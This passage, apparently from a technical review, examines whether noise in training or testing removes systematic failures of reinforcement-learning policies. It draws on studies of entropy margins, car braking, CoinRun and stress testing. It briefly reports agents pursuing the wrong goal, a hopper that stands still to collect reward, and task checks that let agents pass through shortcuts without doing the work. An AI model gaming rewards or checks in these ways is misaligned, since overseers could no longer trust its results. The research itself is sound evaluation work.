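where $\bar G$ is the expected discounted reward from state $x$, $\bar S$ is the expected discounted sum of the policy's entropy at each step, and $\alpha$, called the temperature, sets how much entropy is worth.

Their fenced-cliff example shows how this objective can produce a safety margin without noise in the environment. Three squares in the middle of the bottom row are a cliff, the right-hand column is the target, and the agent loses a point for each move. A fence stops the agent from stepping over the edge, so it has three available actions in squares beside the cliff and four elsewhere. The largest possible entropy is therefore $\ln 3$ (1.10) beside the cliff and $\ln 4$ (1.39) elsewhere. This lowers the value the learner gives to squares beside the cliff and, to a smaller degree, to squares that lead to them. As the temperature rises, the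 policy's most likely route moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target.

To test whether such margins protect against noise, Massiani and colleagues trained agents on a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot in noise-free environments. They then had each policy take its most likely action in every state, with a random amount added to that action, and ran 100 episodes for each temperature. Policies trained at higher temperatures avoided failure under stronger disturbances. The pendulum failed if it leaned more than 90 degrees, and the reward favoured a lean of 40 degrees, which the motor was too weak to hold. Policies trained at low temperatures kept the pendulum as close to this target as they could, while those trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright.

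Policies that keep this margin can fail to do their task. If the learner maximises entropy alone, an agent that starts on the left of the fenced cliff heads for the top left corner and stays away from the target. Training the hopper at high temperatures produced two kinds of robust policy, one that hopped forwards and one that stood still and collected the reward for not falling. The second policy is very safe if only falls count as failures, but if a lack of forward progress also counts, it fails systematically from every starting situation.

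Without a fence, a penalty has to keep the learner off the cliff, and a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

Massiani and colleagues prove that, for any temperature, a large enough penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes. A large enough finite penalty also makes the policy that always takes its most likely action safe. The proof assumes finitely many states and deterministic dynamics, so it covers safety when nothing disturbs the actions. The evidence that the same policies withstand noise is experimental.

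### When training without noise works better

Noise also makes it harder to tell good behaviour from bad. Suppose one way of braking fails in 1% of noisy episodes and another fails in 2%. A learner needs about 1,200 episodes of each before the difference is twice its standard error. If nothing is random, and from a given start one way works and the other fails, one episode of each is enough to tell them apart.

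In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this harm can outweigh the benefit of practising in realistic conditions. They built 60 variants of simple versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, varying the layout, the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle, and the amount of noise. The noise changed the game's transition probabilities, so it could occasionally jump to a state that was unreachable under the normal rules. Some agents trained in the noisy game and others without the added noise, and then both groups played the noisy game. In each condition, the researchers trained 500 agents for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results.

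In many of the variants, agents trained without added noise scored higher. This happened with both Q-learning and SARSA and at both noise levels, and a smaller set of DQN experiments gave consistent results. The effect also appeared with more natural changes, such as ghosts that teleport. However, "noise-free" here means only that the researchers added no noise, since PacMan's ghosts already moved randomly.

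By definition, no policy can score higher on average in the noisy game than the best policy for that game. If agents trained elsewhere score higher in it than agents trained with noise, the latter must have failed to find that best policy. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well these algorithms learn from noisy experience, and a better algorithm or much longer training might reverse the result. The experiment measured average reward, which doesn't show how often either group failed or in which situations.

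To explain these results, Bono and colleagues compared what the two groups of agents had tried during training. Noise-free training tended to work better when both groups had tried nearly the same actions in the same states, and training in the noisy game tended to work better when each group had tried many combinations that the other had not. This fits the idea that noise does more good than harm only when it brings the learner into new situations. However, a second analysis reports a correlation of +0.43 for PacMan between the difference in what the groups had tried and the advantage of noise-free training, while the first analysis implies a negative correlation. Presumably one of the two quantities has the wrong sign.

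Observation noise seems particularly harmful during training. Two different states can produce the same noisy reading, so even unlimited data may not tell the learner which action is right. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* reports that Glossop and colleagues found that policies trained with observation noise did worse on Cart Pole than policies trained without it, at every noise level used in testing. The same paper trained SAC agents on three simulated bodies. Even mild observation noise badly impaired learning on the two harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. Action noise caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels, although the two noise scales are not directly comparable.

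The paper's explanation involves plasticity, a neural network's ability to keep learning from new data. To measure it, the researchers added random offsets to a network's current outputs, trained the network briefly to match the altered values, and recorded what fraction of the error disappeared. On the quadruped, most runs that failed to beat a random policy had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more runs ended up in this state when the noise was stronger. With the strongest observation noise, the Q-values of the standard SAC agents also grew out of control, and training did not recover.

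Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped, and it helped more when observations were noisier. This suggests that some of the damage comes from the learning algorithm and is avoidable. But on the third and easiest task, in which a simulated walker has to run, noise left the networks with more plasticity on average. The researchers suspect that mild noise stopped the agents from settling too early on simple behaviour. Performance on that task was slightly worse in runs with more plasticity, so the extra plasticity did not obviously help.

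### Cars that brake without warning

The studies so far measured returns or success rates. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) searched systematically for the situations in which a policy chooses an unsafe action, before and after they added randomness to its training. Their policy drives a simulated car in a single motorway lane and can brake, accelerate or do neither.

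They first used KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs about moving systems, to prove which actions avoid a collision. A car travelling at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ to stop. The policy's car is safe behind another car if it could still stop in time when the car in front brakes as hard as possible, allowing for the policy's reaction time. For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared, each needs 40 metres to stop. If the policy's car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres, so it has to leave an extra 10 metres.

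A second program then searched the policy's neural network for states in which a collision was still avoidable but the network chose an action outside the proven-safe set. It returned these states as counterexample regions, which are connected blocks of states bounded by flat surfaces. The researchers simulated the policy from representative states in the regions to see which ones led to crashes.

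The first policy trained in the simulator's ordinary traffic, where cars in front rarely brake hard. The search found 14,917 regions where it was unsafe, and it crashed in 996 of 1,000 tests in which the car in front made an emergency stop. The second policy trained in traffic where each car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at every control step and then continued to brake. A car therefore had an 80% chance of starting to brake within ten steps, so the policy often met sudden braking in training. It had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking car, but the search still found 11,059 unsafe regions.

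| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stops by other cars in training | Rare | 15% chance of starting at each step |
| Starting states in training | Simulator's default | 80% from states where a crash was avoidable |
| Neural network | Larger | Two layers of 16 neurons |
| Training steps | 20,000 (the default) | Best version, after 22,000 of 40,000 |
| Policy's own brakes in the braking test | Weaker than in training | Same strength as in training |
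| Cars covered by the safety search | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Crashes in 1,000 tests with a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from the regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from the regions, braking car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Too many things changed between the two policies for the comparison to isolate the effect of the random braking. Crashes fell from 996 to none, but the second policy also had better starting states and an easier braking test. The number of regions fell by about a quarter, but regions differ in size, and their number depends on the shape of the network and on how many cars the search covers. The drop therefore doesn't show that the second policy was unsafe in a quarter fewer situations. Simulations from the second policy's regions produced more crashes, although there were fewer regions.

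Simulator errors caused a few of these crashes. In 181 simulations with ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking car, the policy's car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, although the proof rules out such crashes. The simulator's time steps were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. Almost all the crashes caused by the policy's own choices remained.

Prebet and colleagues attribute the first policy's failures partly to the rarity of emergency stops in training and partly to a narrow range of starting states. Rarity no longer convincingly explains the second policy's failures. Unusual combinations of distance and speed seem a more likely cause, because random braking does not guarantee that the learner encounters all of them. The small network or short training may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

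The researchers made the first policy safer without retraining it by adding software that replaced any action outside the proven-safe set. Crashes with a braking car fell from 99.6% of tests to zero, and the average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. This worked because they already had an exact condition for safe driving, whereas random braking gives the learner only examples to infer it from.

### Taking over from another agent

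A simulated walking robot normally starts every episode in almost the same posture and then stays close to its usual gait. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested how well it continues from other states. They trained 160 agents on four simulated robots, took states from the middle of each agent's most successful episodes, and had other agents take over from there. An agent failed if the robot fell, or otherwise triggered the simulator's stopping rule, within a fixed number of steps. The agents that had originally reached these states almost always continued without failing, so it was possible to succeed from them.

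The table shows the percentage of failures when agents took over from others trained with SAC. The agents in the last column were trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, with added protection against small, deliberately harmful changes to their observations.

| Robot | Original agents | SAC | TD3 | PPO | PPO with robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 | 38.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 65.1 |
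| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8 | 26.9 | 35.9 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4 | 32.6 | 44.1 | 62.1 | 40.8 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The condition "the humanoid is in a posture typical of another agent" therefore predicts failure with high precision for most of these algorithms. The failures extend beyond one pair, since humanoid agents trained with PPO also failed from 81.6% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. In videos, Lan and colleagues saw that each SAC agent kept the upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that took over from another had to return the body to its own usual posture, and it often fell while trying.

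SAC did best in most comparisons. Its entropy regularisation made agents choose actions partly at random throughout training, but they still failed from more than a third of the humanoid states in the table. The robust training reduced failures for the humanoid and the hopper but not for the two-legged walker. It prepared agents for small errors in sensor readings, whereas another agent's posture is a large change in the true state. Because this training used chosen disturbances, it isn't direct evidence about random observation noise, but random noise of a similar size would not produce the postures missing from training either.

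More varied starting states did help. When Lan and colleagues started most training episodes from states that other agents had reached, the result depended on how many agents supplied them. These are the failure rates of the humanoid's SAC agents when they took over from SAC agents they had not met in training:

| Agents supplying starting states | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| 1 | 55.7% |
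| 2 | 41.5% |
| 4 | 24.0% |
| 8 | 11.4% |
| 16 | 13.2% |

When a single agent supplied the starting states, failures became more common, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's way of moving. The benefit appeared only when the starting states covered several styles of movement, and it levelled off after eight.

Training extra agents takes a lot of computation, so Lan and colleagues also tried restarting episodes from states that the same learner had visited earlier in its training. Choosing these states at random reduced the failure rate from 38.0% to 19.7%. Drawing five at a time and using the one with the lowest Q-value, from which the learner expected the least reward, reduced it to 5.8%. Ordinary performance did not decline. Agents trained this way still failed from 25% of the states reached by the robustly trained humanoids, compared with 84% for ordinary SAC.

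### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a simpler example of a case where noise does not provide the training experience a policy needs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, as in the original game, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as though it were maximising a different reward, in this case one for moving right.

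An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. This was only 3.63 percentage points better than a policy that switches at random between three ways of moving right, and the researchers suggest that the difference could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. "The coin is not at the end" is thus a loose condition for predicting failure, with a precision of about 41%.

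The 100,000 training levels randomised the platforms, gaps and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Even if random actions had made the character stumble, it would still have collected the coin in exactly those episodes in which it reached the end. A policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs right therefore receive the same reward in every episode, so the reward does not favour either.

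Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Agents became much better at pursuing the coin when that share was just 2% (2,000 levels in a set of 100,000), and more randomisation helped further. If an agent that runs to the right misses the coin in 41% of the randomised levels, it loses only about 0.8% of its total reward, but apparently that was enough for the algorithm to learn from.

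The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with different ranges of coin positions. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level collected coins placed anywhere in the level at test time.

A similar change was less effective in a maze where an agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner in the test, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Results improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is possibly because an agent that heads for the top right still gets close to the cheese when the region is small, so it loses little reward by following the wrong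 rule. In the 2% of CoinRun levels with a moved coin, the coin could be anywhere, so an agent that ran to the end could miss it completely.

In another version of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random from the start of training. It was then tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem 89% of the time. Randomising the position had prevented the agent from relying on location, but every line in training was yellow, so it had never needed to distinguish the line's shape from its colour. Going to the gem is a failure if the designer wanted the agent to follow shape. To prevent it, the designer would have had to notice before training that the line was always yellow, and vary its colour.

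## How can tests show whether noise has removed a failure?

After adding noise, a team will probably check the result by comparing failure rates or rerunning old failures. Either check can miss a failure region that remains. A better test uses many random runs to compare failures when a stated condition holds with failures when it doesn't, which can take thousands of episodes.

### Lower averages and lucky reruns

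The overall failure rate alone can't show whether noise has removed a systematic failure. Suppose a policy always fails from the 1% of starts that meet some condition, and fails 1% of the time from all other starts. Its overall failure rate is 1.99%. After retraining with noise, the policy still always fails from the starts that meet the condition, but fails only 0.1% of the time from the others. The overall rate drops to 1.1%, even though the systematic failure remains. If retraining had instead removed the systematic failure but raised the failure rate from the other starts to 2%, the overall rate would have barely changed, to 1.98%.

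A single rerun of an old failure is also weak evidence. With noise on, the late-braking cart described earlier passes one rerun in five even though its fault remains. Rerunning only the failures also introduces a bias. If every start has a 10% chance of failing, a tester who runs 1,000 starts will see about 100 failures. If the tester then makes a change that has no effect and reruns only those 100, about 90 will pass, and the change will seem to have fixed 90% of the failures. The other 900 starts would produce about 90 new failures, but the tester never reruns them.

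A rerun may fail differently from the original run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which tries to reduce failing tests of lifts and robots to their essential steps, describes this problem for a small rover. If noise changes where the rover leaves its course, software that groups failures by that location may count one fault as two, or two nearby faults as one. A tester should therefore record how each episode failed as well as whether it did.

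### Fixed seeds and repeated runs

Many test suites avoid these problems by removing chance. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that determines all of the simulator's random numbers. A deterministic policy then gets the same result on every rerun, which is convenient for debugging. Lin and colleagues achieved this with a single fixed seed.

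The drawback of a fixed key is that it reduces noise to a single sequence of disturbances. If $p(x)=0.3$, about 30% of keys lead to a failure and the rest to a success, but repeating the test with the same key always gives the same result.

To estimate $p(x)$, a tester has to run the policy repeatedly from the same start, with a fresh seed each time, and count the failures. A few runs are not enough, because a start with a 10% failure probability will produce no failures in ten runs 35% of the time.

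Repeats also use up runs that could have gone to other starts. If a tester runs each of $m$ random starts $k$ times, the variance of the estimated overall failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p(X)] + \frac{E[p(X)(1-p(X))]}{k}\right).$$

For a fixed total of $mk$ runs, this is smallest when $k=1$, so a tester who wants only the average should never repeat a start. But single runs cannot show whether the same starts keep failing. Two runs per start can, because they give an estimate of the repeat rate, which is the chance that a failed start fails again under a new seed:

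$$R = \frac{E[p(X)^2]}{E[p(X)]}.$$

The repeat rate $R$ is 1 if every start either always fails or always succeeds, and it equals the overall failure rate if all starts are equally risky. Suppose a policy always fails from 2% of starts and never fails from the rest. If noise makes it fail half the time from 4% of starts instead, the overall failure rate is still 2%, but $R$ falls from 1 to 0.5. A high repeat rate is not enough to show that failures are systematic, because they must also be predictable from a condition.

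### A direct experiment

The following experiment measures what noise does to a known failure of a finished policy:

1. Fix the policy. Stop all learning, and turn off any random sampling of its actions.
2. Write down a loose condition, a definition of failure, and the result that would count as removal. Choose the condition from one set of failures and test it on another. If the failures come from a training log, rerun them first, because Xu and colleagues found that many such records no longer hold for the final policy.
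3. Choose one kind of noise and several levels of it, including zero. For Cart Pole, the environment might reverse 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of pushes.
4. Draw starts at random inside the condition, and separately outside it. Run each start twice at every noise level, with a new seed each time.
5. Run a reference policy from the same starts at the same noise levels.
6. Compare the failure rates inside and outside the condition, the repeat rates and the kinds of failure.

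Separate draws are necessary in step 4 because a condition that holds for 1% of starts would otherwise get only 1% of the runs. The overall failure rate is still $q\,r_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{out}}$, where $q$ is the share of starts for which the condition holds, and $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are the failure rates when it does and doesn't hold.

The reference policy helps to separate the policy's own faults from situations that no policy could survive. Let $p^*(x)$ be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from $x$ with the noise on. A reference policy's failure probability $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ can't be lower than this, so

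$$p(x) - p_{\text{ref}}(x) \le p(x) - p^*(x).$$

The measured gap in failures between the learned policy and the reference policy is a minimum estimate of how much of the failure is due to the learned policy. It is a minimum because when both policies fail, the situation may be impossible, or the reference may have the same weakness.

These invented results show why the reference matters:

| Pushes reversed | Policy, inside condition | Policy, outside | Reference, inside | Reference, outside |
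|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 55% | 20% | 50% | 18% |

At 5%, noise weakens the failure, but the policy still fails 58 percentage points more often than the reference inside the condition. At 20%, the two policies fail almost equally often there, and the condition is a much weaker predictor of failure. A tester without a reference policy might conclude that noise had almost removed the systematic failure, when it had made the task too hard for both policies.

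Testing the effect of noise in *training* takes more work because the tester has to train several policies with noise and several without, then test all of them with the noise off and on. One policy is a single sample of what the training method produces, even if it is tested for 10,000 episodes. If five policies trained with noise all lack the fault, up to 45% of training runs could still produce it (at 95% confidence). The new policies may also fail under other conditions, so the tester needs to search for those as well as check the old one.

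### How many runs it takes

If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p \le 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred passes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. If a policy fails in 1% of runs, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The tool *ProbTest* (2025) automates this repetition for programs that involve chance. In its experiments with trained policies, it caught existing failures in at least 99% of attempts, though its setting required only 95%.

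A test needs many more episodes if some of them fail. In *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies from outside vendors, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculate how many episodes are needed to show that a failure rate is below 5% at 90% confidence. The number is 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten, and 2,275 with a hundred.

Comparing two noise levels is harder than bounding one rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, using the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the comparison needs about

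$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. For small rates, detecting that noise has halved a failure rate $p$ takes about $47/p$ runs per arm.

A loose condition can reduce the amount of testing needed. The Cart Pole policy failed in 0.226% of random episodes. In the earlier hypothetical example, a condition covered 10% of starts and 80% of that policy's failures, so the failure rate was 1.8% inside the condition and 0.05% outside it.

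| Difference to detect | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | 430 |
| From 0.226% to 0.113%, over all starts | 21,000 |
| From 1.8% to 0.9%, inside the condition | 2,600 |
| From 0.05% to 0.10%, outside the condition | 47,000 |

Testing inside the condition needs only about an eighth as many runs as testing everywhere. As the last row shows, ruling out a doubling of failures elsewhere takes far more runs than showing that the known failure has halved. A team with a small budget can easily end up with good evidence that noise weakened the known failure but almost none about whether it added new ones.

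### The nearest published experiment

A limited search found no published experiment that combines all of these steps. CORE-RL comes closest because it tests fixed policies across a grid of noise levels, with many episodes at each. For each of three simulated robots, GS and colleagues trained one policy with each of four algorithms. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting and counted an episode as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded a limit on unsafe behaviour.

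For each setting, they calculated a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate at which seeing so few failures would still be reasonably likely. The bound uses exact binomial probabilities, so it remains valid when failures are very rare. They made each bound stricter to keep the overall confidence at 90% across all the settings in a grid. A policy passed if its bound was at most 5%.

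The table shows failure rates for SafetyPointGoal, where a small robot has to reach a goal while limiting its contact with hazards. TRPO is an algorithm related to PPO, and the "Lagrangian" versions add a self-adjusting penalty for unsafe behaviour during training. The noise was uniform, and its size depended on the range of each reading or action.

| Algorithm | No noise | Observation noise 0.05 | Observation noise 0.10 | Action noise 0.10 |
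|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 10.8% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 24.1% | 27.7% | 12.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.8% | 40.5% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.9% | 25.2% | 48.3% | 2.9% |

Observation noise made every policy much worse, while action noise made almost no difference. TRPO-Lagrangian was the safest policy without noise, but it failed far more often than PPO or TRPO at the higher level of observation noise. Gaussian observation noise was even more harmful, raising PPO's failure rate to 45.8%.

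In another task, a four-legged robot had to run without going too fast, and observation noise replaced one kind of failure with another. The PPO-Lagrangian policy's overall failure rate fell from 80.9% to 58.6%. Safety violations dropped from 79.7% of episodes to none, but failures to complete the task rose from 1.6% to 58.6%. One likely reason for the drop in violations is that the robot has little time to exceed the safety limit when an episode ends early.

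Some of the passes and fails were also due to chance. For a simulated car, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed the 5% test without noise but passed it with a little action noise. Its measured failure rates were 4.60% without noise and 4.44% with it, a difference of only about half its standard error. An engineer who looked only at whether the policy passed might think that noise had made it safe.

GS and colleagues did not split their results by starting conditions or compare them with a reference policy that could show which failures were avoidable. Their results are good evidence that noise changes how often these policies fail, but they cannot show whether the failures stayed in the same situations. Because each algorithm was trained only once, the results are weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

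### Failures too rare for random testing

If a failure is rare enough, a tester may never find the region where it occurs. Uesato and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the $3/n$ rule, a random tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than it took to train the policy. The researchers also tested 50 versions of the policy from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so the tester had no basis for choosing among those 36.

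They instead learned which starts were risky from earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random starts, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell, which took a median of 33 episodes. For a driving policy, the median was 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

Finding a failure quickly does not show how common failures are. Uesato and colleagues point out that, in a noisy environment, the fastest way to get any failure is to rerun the single riskiest start over and over, which gives no information about the rest of the region. To estimate the overall failure rate, they tested risky starts more often and then gave their failures less weight:

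$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c(x_i,Z_i).$$

The weight $w(x_i)$ is how often the start occurs naturally divided by how often the tester chooses it. If nothing is random, a tester who knew which starts fail should run only those. With noise, the best frequency for equally common starts is proportional to $\sqrt{p(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of failure from start $x$, so a start that fails 1% of the time should get a tenth as many runs as one that always fails. Using predicted failure probabilities, the method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

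The failures of weaker policies help predict those of the policy being tested only if both fail in similar situations, and noise during later training could change those situations. Simulators pose a similar problem, since failures in simulation often don't carry over to reality. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) therefore combines many simulator results with a few tests of the target system. Its method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling on driving, robot-arm and walking tasks.

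A search that finds no failures does not prove there are none. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) first check a simplified map of a policy's behaviour for unsafe routes. If they find none, they then search risky states that the data rarely covered, because the map may be missing an unsafe route.

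### Searching for the likeliest disturbance

Those methods mostly choose the starting situation, but a tester can also search through the noise itself. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If $z_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of the simulator, the task is to

$$\text{maximise } \prod_t P(z_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the episode ending in failure.}$$

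One method trains a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the disturbances. At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so adding up the rewards has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. The agent also gets a large bonus if the episode ends in failure. Otherwise it gets a penalty that depends on how far the episode was from failing, which guides the search before it has found any failures.

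When a simulator hides its internal state, the agent can choose the random seed for each step, and replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly. Lee and colleagues used this form of adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, to find the most likely ways for two or three aircraft to come dangerously close. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ships' systems.

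The method could help show whether a fault has survived the noise. In the earlier gridworld, the most likely path to the wrong exit involves no slips, because the policy goes there by itself. Beside the cliff, every failure requires at least one slip. If the most likely failure from a given starting state requires almost no disturbance, the original fault is probably still there.

However, the probability of the most likely failing sequence can be far below the total probability of failure. Suppose the environment reverses each of 20 pushes with probability 5%, and the pole falls if it reverses three or more. Each sequence with exactly three reversals has a probability of 0.005%, but there are so many failing sequences that the pole falls 7.5% of the time. A tester still needs repeated random runs to measure $p(x)$.

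Lee and colleagues also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and searches for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. They used it to compare ACAS X with the system it was designed to replace. This approach would suit the reference policy in the direct experiment because it searches for failures that a different policy would have avoided.

### Keeping the cause and changing the details

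Even a failure that recurs under many seeds may depend on an incidental detail of the start. Similarly, the agents that had memorised the mazes described earlier coped well with sticky actions but failed in new mazes. A tester who suspects a cause should therefore keep it and change everything else.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies failures in language-model agents, which carry out computer tasks such as editing code or analysing data. An agent might, for example, calculate a correct result but stop before saving the required file. The software proposes an explanation for the failure and builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger. If the first task was to analyse a spreadsheet, a sibling might involve a database and a different file format but still require the agent to save its result. The software then checks whether the agent makes the same mistake.

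It tested 119 explanations in this way but ran too few siblings to judge 25 of them. For 48 of the other 94, the error recurred in none of the siblings. For 20, the error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings, and the remaining 26 were in between. So about half of the plausible explanations that could be judged received no support once the details changed.

That does not prove those 48 errors were specific to one task. The minimum was three siblings, normally with three attempts at each, and nine attempts without the error are compatible with a recurrence rate of up to 28% if the attempts are independent. Counting a sibling when the error occurs in only one of three attempts also makes an occasional error look more consistent. An error with a 30% chance per attempt would appear in 66% of siblings.

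Huang and colleagues accept a new task only if a reference solution passes it, doing nothing fails it, and a separate reviewing agent finds no defects. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, the first checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer rejected another 638. The most common defect was a shortcut that made it possible to pass without doing the intended work.

A Cart Pole tester could use the same approach by keeping the condition "near the left end and moving left" fixed while varying the pole's length, the cart's mass and the pole's starting angle. If the policy fails in most of these variations and a reference policy succeeds, the condition probably describes a real fault. If the failures disappear, the condition was probably incomplete, and the tester should find out what it was missing before concluding that noise removed them.

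## Does noise make a policy harder to exploit?

Random tests measure how often a policy fails in situations that come up by chance, but an opponent picks situations deliberately. How well noise protects the policy depends on what the opponent can choose, what it sees, and how many attempts it gets.

### Average failures and the worst case

Exploitability, the opponent's gain from the best response to a fixed policy, has an exact definition when the two sides have directly opposed interests. Let $u(\pi,\sigma)$ be the opponent's expected payoff when policy $\pi$ faces opponent $\sigma$. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

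$$e(\pi) = \max_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma) - v, \qquad v = \min_{\pi'}\max_\sigma u(\pi',\sigma).$$

Here $v$ is what the best opponent would get against the best possible policy. Nobody can calculate the maximum for a game as large as Go, but any trained opponent gives a lower bound on it, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

Suppose the opponent gets 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and some policy could avoid failing whatever the opponent did. Then $v=0$, and exploitability is the highest failure probability an opponent can cause. If the opponent only picks the start $x$, exploitability is $\max_x p(x)$, whereas the overall failure rate is the average of $p(x)$.

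Noise can lower a policy's average failure rate without lowering its failure probability from the worst starting position. In the earlier gridworld, if there had been no cliff-edge path, random slips would have roughly halved the overall failure rate by freeing the agent from the loop. An opponent who placed the agent deep in the wrong-exit area would still have won almost every time. Start noise can do the reverse. In the example of the failure region on a line, start noise with $\sigma=2$ reduced the worst failure probability from 100% to 38% but left the total amount of failure unchanged.

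Very strong noise can also reduce exploitability by raising $v$. If the environment reverses so many pushes that no policy can keep the pole up, the opponent gains nothing by studying this particular policy, but the policy has not improved. It is therefore safer to report the worst-case failure probability alongside exploitability.

Randomness helps in games where the opponent has to guess a hidden move. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. If noise replaces 30% of those choices with random ones, the player plays rock 80% of the time, and an opponent who always plays paper gains 0.7 per round on average. Fully random play has an exploitability of 0. But in Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, so a perfect player would not need to randomise.

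### Four opponents

The table gives the highest failure probability that each of four opponents can cause, where $c$ is 1 for a failure and $Z$ is the random noise.

| Opponent | Highest failure probability | What random noise costs the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Replays a fixed sequence of moves $a$ | $\max_a E[c(a,Z)]$ | Often nearly everything, since one disturbance can spoil all the later moves |
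| Chooses only the starting situation $x$ | $\max_x E[c(x,Z)]$ | The drop in $p(x)$ at the worst start |
| Reacts at every step, using a strategy $\sigma$ | $\max_\sigma E[c(\sigma,Z)]$ | Mainly extra time, if it can repair the damage |
| Controls the disturbance $z$ | $\max_z c(x,z)$ | Nothing |

The protection noise gives a policy depends on whether the opponent can adapt to the noise or control it. In a hypothetical example, an opponent needs ten moves to close a trap, and noise spoils each move with probability 10%. The opponent has to repeat a spoiled move but suffers no other penalty. An opponent who replays ten fixed moves succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. One who notices spoiled moves and repeats them, with 15 moves available in all, succeeds 99.8% of the time. An opponent who controls the disturbance spoils none of the moves and always succeeds.

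### An opponent who rearranges the kitchen

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied an opponent that can change only the starting situation. They used Overcooked, a game in which one policy controls two cooks who make and deliver onion soup. Before play began, the opponent could make up to three small changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Wang and Liu chose the changes by using the policy's own network to estimate which ones would most reduce the probability of the policy's usual actions.

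The table averages the mean scores over the six kitchens they tested.

| Training | Standard kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
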